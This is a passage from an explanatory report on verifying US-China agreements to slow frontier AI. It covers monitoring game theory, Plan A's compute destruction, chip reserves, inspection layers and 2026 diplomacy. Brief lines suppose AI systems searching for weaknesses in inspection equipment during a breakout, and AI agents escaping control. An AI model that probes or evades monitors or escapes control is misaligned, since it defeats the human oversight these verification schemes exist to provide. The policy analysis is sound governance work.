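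The longer the pause lasts, the faster the follower could catch up. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so a country's research capacity doubles every year. After one year of full compliance, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years, in 5.7 months. The visible gap in AI capability is still the same as on the first day, because neither country's AI has improved.

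A detection standard that is adequate at first can therefore become too slow during a pause. Suppose inspectors can detect a secret restart within 10 months. That is soon enough at the start of the pause, when the follower would need 12 months to catch up. If the follower restarts a year into the pause, it catches up in 8.6 months, and the inspectors may not find out until more than a month later.

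### How much monitoring is enough

Gan then asks whether both countries would choose to comply and to pay for the monitoring. The payoffs are the same for each country.

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond in time (T) | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause (C) | 2.5 |
| Both countries race (R) | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival breaks out (S) | 0.6 |

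If inspectors catch the follower in time, the leader restarts and both countries are back in a race, worth 1.0 to each. If they don't, the follower gets 3.2. Let q be the chance that they catch it in time. Cheating is then worth qR + (1 − q)T, and complying is at least as good if

(1 − q)(T − R) ≤ C − R.

With these payoffs, the chance of being caught, q, must be at least 1 − 1.5/2.2, or about 32%, to deter cheating.

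The next step is to turn this into an amount of monitoring. Let m be the rate at which inspectors would detect a continuing violation, in findings per month, and let w be the response window in months. If findings come at random at a steady rate, the chance of none within the window is e^(−mw). Substituting this for 1 − q and taking logarithms gives

m ≥ ln((T − R)/(C − R))/w.

ln(2.2/1.5) is 0.383, so m must be at least 0.032 for a 12-month window. If the window is half as long, the inspectors have to work at twice the rate.

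Each country gains C − R, or 1.5, by cooperating instead of racing, so it would refuse an agreement whose monitoring cost more than that. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27m, so m also has an upper limit of 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The two limits meet at a window of 0.383/0.0556, or 6.9 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the leader can restart immediately, the response window equals the catch-up time, which falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9.

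| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost so much that both countries would be better off racing, which has a payoff of 1.0.

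This is a low standard of safety. With the minimum monitoring, a secret restart would still succeed 68% of the time, and a country complies only because the risk isn't worth taking. A government that wanted to cut that chance to 10% would need six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, which is more than three times the most that either country would accept. Defence ministries may well care more about a rival's chance of success than about whether cheating is worth the risk for that rival.

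### What moves the date

The date depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
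| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and does not need to copy | Cooperation never starts |
| The countries are level, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Cheaper monitoring helps most. The 31.8 months in that row is not a true limit, because after that the planned three-year pause would end before a cheat could catch up. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, suggest giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies as one way to avoid waiting for expensive new technology.

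A follower catches up sooner when the rivals are more alike. One that had as much compute as the leader but was six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall below 3.5 months and an agreement between these two countries would become possible, at least for a while.

If the countries are exactly level, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead before monitoring can detect it. An agreement can then work only if a small lead is of little use. The agreement in Gan's example lasts 12.4 months if a cheat needs a lead equal to the first 12 months of full-speed progress, but it cannot start if six months' worth is enough.

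Shared safety research makes cooperation more valuable. In the example, it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 6.8% when both countries comply, which raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and each country is willing to pay more for monitoring. The critical window falls to 5.4 months. But inspectors would have to check the safety research too, and the benefit disappears if this raises the cost of monitoring by more than about 27%.

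None of these dates is a forecast. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration and had no evidence on which to base the value of strategic control. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time are judgments from someone else's scenario. Gan also assumes that losing the lead is decisive in itself. Yet in the main example, a leader that missed the cheating and restarted only when the three-year pause ended would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The deadline therefore matters only if the follower could do something important with a temporary lead.

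The response must also be credible, which depends heavily on how dangerous a race would be. The scenario that supplied some of Gan's inputs is much more pessimistic than the payoffs above, with an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race. At that level of risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart deters nobody. Safety research eventually makes racing less dangerous and the threat credible. In this scenario, cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

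The shrinking of the window depends less on these choices. Growth in compute shrinks the window if the other conditions stay the same, and the window would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing.

### Idle, monitored and destroyed chips

Growth in compute gets harder to undo the longer it continues. Countries that stop building when the pause begins don't have to scrap any chips to keep the original 12-month window. But compute that doubles every six months grows 16-fold in two years, and both countries would then have to scrap 15 of every 16 chips to get back to that window.

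Governments that want to limit compute have three broad choices for the chips they already own.

| What happens to the chips | How the owner could undo it | What the owner loses in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| They sit idle in storage | Reinstall them | All the work they could have done |
| They run permitted work at monitored sites | Change what they run | Only the forbidden uses |
| Inspectors watch their destruction | Make new chips and, if necessary, build a new data centre | The chips themselves |

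Idle chips are the closest equivalent to rifles in a locked container. Their owner can take them back, but removing them gives some warning. Chips in use at a monitored site are less restricted, because the same machines that answer customers' questions can train a forbidden system. A violation there need not involve moving anything, and monitoring can give warning of it but does little to slow it.

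Destruction is the slowest to reverse. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the fastest construction of a major AI data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site would take 12. Replacing the chips would also take time, unless the owner had hidden some. But if the chip factories are still running, the delay lasts only until they replace what the parties scrapped. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a draft treaty, the speaker compares decommissioning a data centre with dismantling nuclear weapons under the START treaties, and stresses that each side must be able to check that the other has done it.

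Destroying chips also weakens the country that has to respond to a violation. In Gan's example, the leader responds by restarting its own programme, and each month the restart takes shortens the agreement by about four months. A leader that had scrapped its chips while the follower hid some would need much longer than a month. This problem of who disarms first is a reason to scrap chips in matched steps, or to keep a reserve that both sides know about.

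### Plan A and its exposed data centres

The most detailed proposal of this kind is *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project that is better known as Plan A. The group presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan was released on 9 July and calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, so that AI development takes perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

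In the scenario, the two governments reach a deal in 2029. They let AI improve gradually, pause its development in 2035 at about the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Nearly all chips would move to licensed data centres that both countries can audit, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary on Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario. The planners think they could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

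The plan restricts new algorithms but lets compute keep growing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, gave the reasons in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Governments can destroy a data centre, he argued, but they "can't really uninvent algorithms". Plentiful compute would also let companies use safer but much less efficient methods. For example, they could run a system whose reasoning people can read, even if it needed ten times the computing power of one whose reasoning they can't.

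More compute makes a breakdown more dangerous, so the plan provides for what the project calls mutually assured compute destruction. It has a technical and a physical version, and Kokotajlo would use both:

- New chips would need a regular code from the rival country and would stop working without it.
- The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada.

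If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the other's sites, and the staff would presumably destroy the chips first. Kokotajlo hopes this would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres near Washington.

Each country would also keep a reserve of chips out of its rival's reach, in proportion to what it had before the deal. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson's critique for Forethought, gives figures that show how much this matters.

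| | Share of compute in use in 2040 | Share of the agreed reserves |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 80% |
| China | 20% | 8% |
| Rest of the world | 45% | 12% |

The reserves would leave both countries with some compute after mutual destruction, much like the rifles a rebel group might keep in case a settlement fails. But they would protect the United States more than China. By 2040 the United States has less than twice as much compute in use as China, but after mutual destruction it would have ten times as much. China would therefore lose most of its relative gains by using the mechanism, which gives it a reason to hesitate.

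The hosts may hesitate too. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient geography instead of as sovereign countries, and doubts that making infrastructure vulnerable will make it stable. In his interview, Kokotajlo answered the same worry about hosts by saying that the particular countries don't matter, and that others would accept in return for money and influence over AI. That is plausible, but it doesn't address the doubt about stability. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, finds that the plan has a lot of detail on destroying compute and almost none on how the parties would make decisions.

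The planners estimate a chance of about 50% that such a deal would break down or seriously decline within its first ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be nearly 7% a year and about 29% over the five-year pause. Alexander cites the fate of New START and the Iran deal as reasons not to stretch the slowdown over many decades. Because a breakdown is this likely, the state of the world after one matters about as much as how well the deal works while it lasts.

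### Stored compute as dry tinder

Davidson accepts the case for slowing down but thinks Plan A could make a collapse much worse. He worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. He calls the accumulated chips "dry tinder" for it.

Compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the planners' own estimate, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion would therefore be about 25 times (5 × 5) as fast as it would have been without the deal, so one that would have taken a year would take two weeks. If the deal collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast and would take less than a day. Companies would also have published algorithms that the deal forbids them to use, and a country that broke the deal could use them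 immediately.

How bad this is depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the plan. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, speeding it up could add little risk. If the risk were 10% because a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the plan might create the danger it was meant to avoid.

Destroying the compute would solve the problem only if it happened quickly. Gan's response windows last months, whereas in Davidson's scenario a few days could be too long. Inspectors would have to spot the violation, perhaps while millions of AI systems searched for weaknesses in the inspection equipment. The rival would then have to reach the data centres before the violator could defend them or copy its new systems elsewhere.

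Davidson worries most about whether a government would enforce the deal. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects the other to retaliate, but with compute, the threat of retaliation discourages the enforcer. If China destroys American data centres after an American violation, it can expect to lose its own. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could replace them, which by then might be most of the physical economy.

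Kokotajlo answers that a government that acts should face very large losses, because otherwise countries would threaten each other's data centres over tariffs. A government would accept such losses only to stop something worse. If other countries were not frightened enough to act, the danger was probably moderate, and the world would still have gained several years to prepare. This holds only if governments judge the danger correctly. Kokotajlo concedes that a bad judgment by regulators is the greatest worry about the project, and under Plan A its effects would arrive much faster.

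A country that expects a race to end in catastrophe will not answer a violation by racing, as Gan's more pessimistic calculation shows, but it has a strong reason to destroy the violator's chips. A country that thinks AI is fairly safe will readily race but won't wreck its economy to prevent a race. An agreement that relies on only one of these threats can therefore fail when a new government with a different view of the risk takes office. Having both available would help, though a country whose view falls between these two might still do neither.

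Davidson suggests a possible fix in which highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy before anyone had checked whether the violation was real. The parties would also have to trust AI with a decision of that size, when they made the agreement because they doubted that AI could be trusted.

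### Building less in the first place

Davidson leans towards the opposite arrangement, in which governments ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. Less compute would then be available to fuel a breakout, and compute growth would no longer shorten Gan's response window. But companies would have less computing power for safer designs, and better software, unlike a data centre, can leak to a secret project.

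His main argument is that a ban on construction is easier to reverse than construction itself. Governments can lift a ban that turns out to be too strict, but if they build first and later find that they cannot detect violations fast enough, they will have to persuade owners to destroy some of the most valuable property in the world.

Kokotajlo and Davidson both appeal to reversibility but reach different conclusions because they mean different things by it. Kokotajlo asks whether a step can physically be undone, and a government can blow up a data centre but cannot erase an idea. Davidson asks whether a government would agree to undo it. Davidson's test seems better for an agreement between rivals, since a step that nobody will agree to undo is irreversible in practice. The case for limiting construction first is therefore fairly strong, as long as software improves slowly enough for inspectors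 to keep up. If software improved faster, a secret project might need so few chips that a ban on building more would hardly slow it.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Kokotajlo said he would be very happy with a version of Plan A that banned new data centres. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's launch post, one person who had worked on the scenario preferred heavy restrictions on the supply of compute and thought these might gain 15 to 30 years on their own. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further. It proposes postponing superintelligence, possibly for decades, and introducing the full restrictions in stages.

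### Leaving an agreement on purpose

Countries may also want to relax or leave an agreement openly. Finke considers an agreement between the NATO countries and China that caps the compute used to train a single AI system. He distinguishes relaxation conditions, which allow the parties to raise the cap, from termination conditions, which end the agreement. He expects the parties to raise the cap gradually, so that they can stop if a step turns out badly.

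Earlier treaties give little guidance on when that should happen. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that had specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. The agreements mainly covered what happens when one country wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

A fixed end date would be easy to verify, but AI companies that expected the limits to lapse could spend the last months preparing to race. A panel of experts could decide when AI was safe enough, but governments might not accept its judgment. Finke recommends a compromise in which the limits last for a fixed period and a new organization uses that time to work out the conditions for relaxing them. This postpones the hardest question, which is what those conditions should be, but it gives the organization a deadline for answering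 it.

Finke would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, after four months' notice. He has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to rival the leading members and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest such data centre took about four months to build, so members would be free to respond by the time the new one was ready. This notice period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

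The notice period also has to protect the members from each other. If the departing country keeps to the limits until its notice runs out, the others can prepare and restart on the same day. But if Gan's follower restarted in secret two years into the pause, when catching up takes 5.7 months, and gave notice 1.7 months later, it would catch up with the leader on the day it became free to leave. A longer notice period would not prevent this, because the follower could announce its withdrawal earlier. Inspectors would have to keep full access until the notice period ended, and the other members would need the right to restart as soon as they found a violation.

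## Building verification before AI limits take effect

Inspectors can protect a country that obeys a limit only if they can already detect violations when the limit takes effect. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Americans and the Soviets argued over whether verification had to be in place before limits took effect.

In June of that year Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new UN commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once these controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, and work out the controls separately.

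Either order would have left one side vulnerable. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Even after disposing of them, the Americans would have known how to build more. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no reliable way to detect the bomb project that the Soviet Union was secretly running. The two governments also disagreed over whether a permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishment for a violation.

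The commission endorsed the American plan at the end of the year by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Stalin was determined to have one, so a better sequence might not have saved the talks. But the two governments never tried a smaller step, such as the survey of the world's uranium that Baruch wanted as one of the authority's first tasks.

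### Moving too early or too late

The leading country in AI has much less of a head start than the United States had in 1946. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

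A country that obeys a limit that no one verifies could therefore lose its lead and gain little safety. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an insecure AI system that makes it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction. The danger would be much the same whichever country built the system.

Even imperfect checks can change whether a country accepts a limit. Suppose a country gains 10 if both sides comply and loses 30 if it complies while its rival secretly cheats, which it thinks is 40% likely. The table shows what the agreement is worth to that country, assuming that whenever inspectors catch a violation in time, both sides go back to racing, which is worth zero.

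| Share of violations caught in time | Value of the agreement | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6 | Refuse |
| 60% | 0.6 × 10 − 0.16 × 30 = 1.2 | Sign |
| 90% | 0.6 × 10 − 0.04 × 30 = 4.8 | Sign |

The better checks are worth having, but if they take several more years to develop and the country waits for them, it would spend those years racing instead of under an agreement it was already willing to sign.

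Waiting may also make the eventual limit harder to check. Scher and colleagues warn that if limits are delayed, chips are more likely to spread, more companies may learn to make them, and AI may begin to speed up its own development. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less computing power each year. If efficiency tripled every year, a training run of a size that governments consider safe today would, in two years, produce a model that now takes nine times as much computing power to train. Governments would then have to lower the limit and check many more sites.

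### A path in stages

Scher and colleagues sketch how the United States and China might build up to a binding agreement, in what they call "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". The table's last column adds what a country would risk at each stage if its rival were dishonest.

| Stage | What the two countries do | What a country risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundations | Issue a joint declaration, track chips, start research on verification | Very little |
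| 2. Disclosure | Report each year, in confidence, on their most consequential AI systems and data centres; give notice of large training runs | Some secrets |
| 3. Testing | Negotiate limits and try out ways of checking how chips are used | More secrets |
| 4. Limits | Ban large training runs, move chips to monitored sites, restrict research | Its position in AI |
| 5 and 6. Preparation and development | Solve the safety problems, then build superintelligence | Depends on how well the limits still work |

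The joint declaration would include a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. The yearly reports would cover each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the locations of the data centres, but not the algorithms or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system).

Nobody could fully check these early reports, but they would still be useful. A government that had declared 40 data centres would have to explain a forty-first if a satellite found it. The reports would also give inspectors a baseline, although it could be very misleading. El Salvador's rebels left weapons they expected to need out of their inventory.

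Like Washington's plan in 1946, this sequence puts controls before limits. It is easier to accept because both countries would submit to the same checks and neither has a monopoly to protect. The leading country could still benefit from staying in the first three stages, where it can keep racing while it talks. The trailing country would therefore be wise to ask for dates and a test for deciding when each stage is complete. The sketch has neither, whereas the McCloy–Zorin principles at least required a review before each new stage.

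In the fourth stage, the agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many calculations as the ban would allow. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a monitored site. By a rough estimate, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level, so inspectors could concentrate on larger sites.

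A country could also request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search departing vehicles. But the decision requires consensus on an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. Baruch had tried to avoid such a veto. Scher and colleagues partly make up for the veto by letting both countries run their own verification, with access to everything the inspectors learn. A refusal would also make other governments more suspicious, as Iran's refusal to open its bombed sites has.

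### What still has to be built

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a country's declared computing matches its description, and that the country has no large amount of undeclared computing. The paper, which draws on interviews with 18 experts, considers work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. It proposes six layers of checks, each of which could eventually verify compliance on its own.

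| Layer | What it checks | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Records kept by the chips of the work they have done | Thoroughly vetted designs, built into the leading chips |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Devices that both sides trust, and a way to analyse the data |
| Sensors in the data centre | Whether power use and other measurements add up to the declared work | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and secure computers for rerunning samples |
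| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who know of a violation | Little technology, but staff need protection |
| Interviews with staff | Whether different people's accounts agree | Little technology |
| National intelligence | Signs of hidden sites or false declarations | Already in use, but hard for other countries to confirm |

The first three layers would reveal the most about what the chips are doing, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could defeat them until researchers make substantial progress. The last three could provide some assurance with little preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

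Several weak layers may be enough to discourage cheating. If each of the three layers that rely on people had a 15% chance of exposing a violation in time, and their successes were independent, together they would have a 39% chance, more than the 32% needed to deter cheating in Gan's example. But the layers may not be independent, because a small and loyal team would defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. In the worst case, the combined chance would stay at 15%.

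Developing the missing technology requires money and testing as well as science. Baker and colleagues recommend voluntary pilot programmes for companies, and exercises in which experts try to break a proposed system before any government relies on it. Until somebody runs such trials, estimates of how long the work will take are largely guesses. Sceptics expect years of research before a slowdown could begin, according to Choussat and Khoja, who disagree with them.

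### Inspectors inside the companies

Choussat and Khoja think governments can start without the new devices. In August 2026 they proposed whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read, but not change, the companies' messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. They could also question staff and examine the hardware.

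Much of the monitoring already exists, because most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments. Inspectors could start with the largest computing jobs and ask what each is for. This would let them enforce quite specific rules, such as limiting how long AI agents do research without supervision, or allowing further training of a model for medical uses but not for general capabilities. AI systems could help them search the logs if the two governments agreed on a system they both trusted.

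Inspectors would look for undeclared projects by comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the chips they had seen, then checking satellite images and electricity use. This is plausible while a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips. But several of those companies are in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, so Washington and Beijing would need help from other governments.

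Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart also argued in 2024 that physical inspections of data centres could often stand in for technical methods that do not exist yet. The agreement that Scher and colleagues later proposed would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant controls on the chips would come later and allow fewer visits.

The technical case for starting now is therefore fairly strong, though nobody has tried whole-lab inspection between rival countries. Choussat and Khoja compare it to American and Russian inspectors counting nuclear warheads on each other's bases. But the warheads were usually covered, so inspectors could count them without learning their design, whereas inspectors in an AI company would have to read the designs themselves.

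### Secrets and targets

Choussat and Khoja answer that states can already steal most of these secrets. Researchers move between companies and share discoveries widely inside them, and spies can bribe staff or break into networks. That reduces the additional loss from inspections, but an inspector allowed to read everything would still learn more, and sooner, than a spy who has to avoid being caught.

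The loss could also make the agreement less stable. In the simplified version of Gan's model, if the follower's inspectors had already brought home enough ideas to close half the gap, the follower would catch up about eight months after a secret restart instead of 12. Inspections would then have to detect a restart four months sooner to offset the leaked ideas.

Baker and colleagues would reduce the leakage by having secure equipment analyse the data and report only whether a rule had been broken. They would also limit verification to very large computing projects and have both sides vet the equipment. This protects secrets better than human inspectors can, but much of the equipment hasn't been built yet. Governments that want to begin soon might use inspectors to check only the few most important rules, and keep the inspectors away from the rest of a company's research.

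Inspection can also reveal where to attack. The yearly reports would list the locations and capacities of data centres, and the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would allow a country, as a last resort, to destroy another's AI hardware to stop it from building superintelligence. A rival could therefore use reports meant to reassure it to choose targets. This adds little danger for the largest commercial sites, which are hard to hide, but much more for military ones. Nepal's Maoists took a similar risk when they put their weapons in storage containers.

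Baker and colleagues see a further danger in devices that can switch chips off as well as monitor them, because whoever controls such a device has power over another country's economy. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of it. That would prevent a rash shutdown but also slow the response to a real violation.

### What a country can do alone

A country can safely take an early step alone if it would lose little when its rival does nothing in return. Scher and colleagues list many steps that meet this test, although they do not sort them this way. A government can track chips and data centres on its own territory, fund research on monitoring devices, train inspectors and require companies to report important advances to it confidentially. It can also prepare for serious AI incidents. All of these steps would help it manage its own companies even if no agreement followed.

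Such steps can't prove good faith in the way Kydd describes, because a government that planned to cheat would also be willing to fund research on sensors. Inviting the rival's experts to test monitoring equipment at one working data centre would be more convincing. It would expose some secrets, but only at that site.

Some other steps are better if rivals take them together. A country that published the locations of all its data centres would give its rival a list of targets and get nothing in return. One that stopped training its best systems could lose its lead within months. Scher and colleagues also want governments to avoid building secret data centres, but it is harder to say whether a country should do this alone. It would make a later agreement easier to verify, but would leave the government without a reserve if the talks failed.

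### From an open letter to Shenzhen

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The request is modest because the tools would make a slowdown possible without committing anyone to one, so people who disagree about whether AI should slow down can still agree to build them.

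The two governments had begun to talk by September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, they held a first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in the United States. President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, where the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

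US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hoped to agree on protocols for the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups, according to 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. By mid-November the governments had still not publicly explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

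Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to test advanced AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the summit, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

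The clearest reported result was an understanding that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither side had explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reported a broader agreement on safety, but this is weak evidence of a new commitment. BigGo is a news aggregator, and ChinaTechNews.com (2026) reported that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails.

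There is even less to assess from the November round of the dialogue. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) wrote in Caixin that it was still due that month, and no public account of its results seems to have appeared by early December. Abiri proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

The two governments have completed parts of the first two stages of the path that Scher and colleagues sketch. They have a channel and some shared language, but no announced plan to exchange reports on data centres, give notice of large training runs or develop verification together. An incident channel can help a government warn its rival about an accident, but it does not help much against cheating, because a government that was breaking an agreement would have no reason to report itself.

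Trade in chips may offer a way to advance verification. BigGo Finance reported that Washington tightened controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the summit, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new curbs could strain relations. Baker and colleagues suggest that checking how exported chips are used could replace some blanket bans. China could then buy more chips if it let monitors confirm that the chips were not being used for forbidden work, and both countries would gain experience with the monitoring equipment before either relied on it to enforce a limit. The United States would still have to decide what to do if the monitoring failed, because it could stop further sales but could not easily recover chips already sold.
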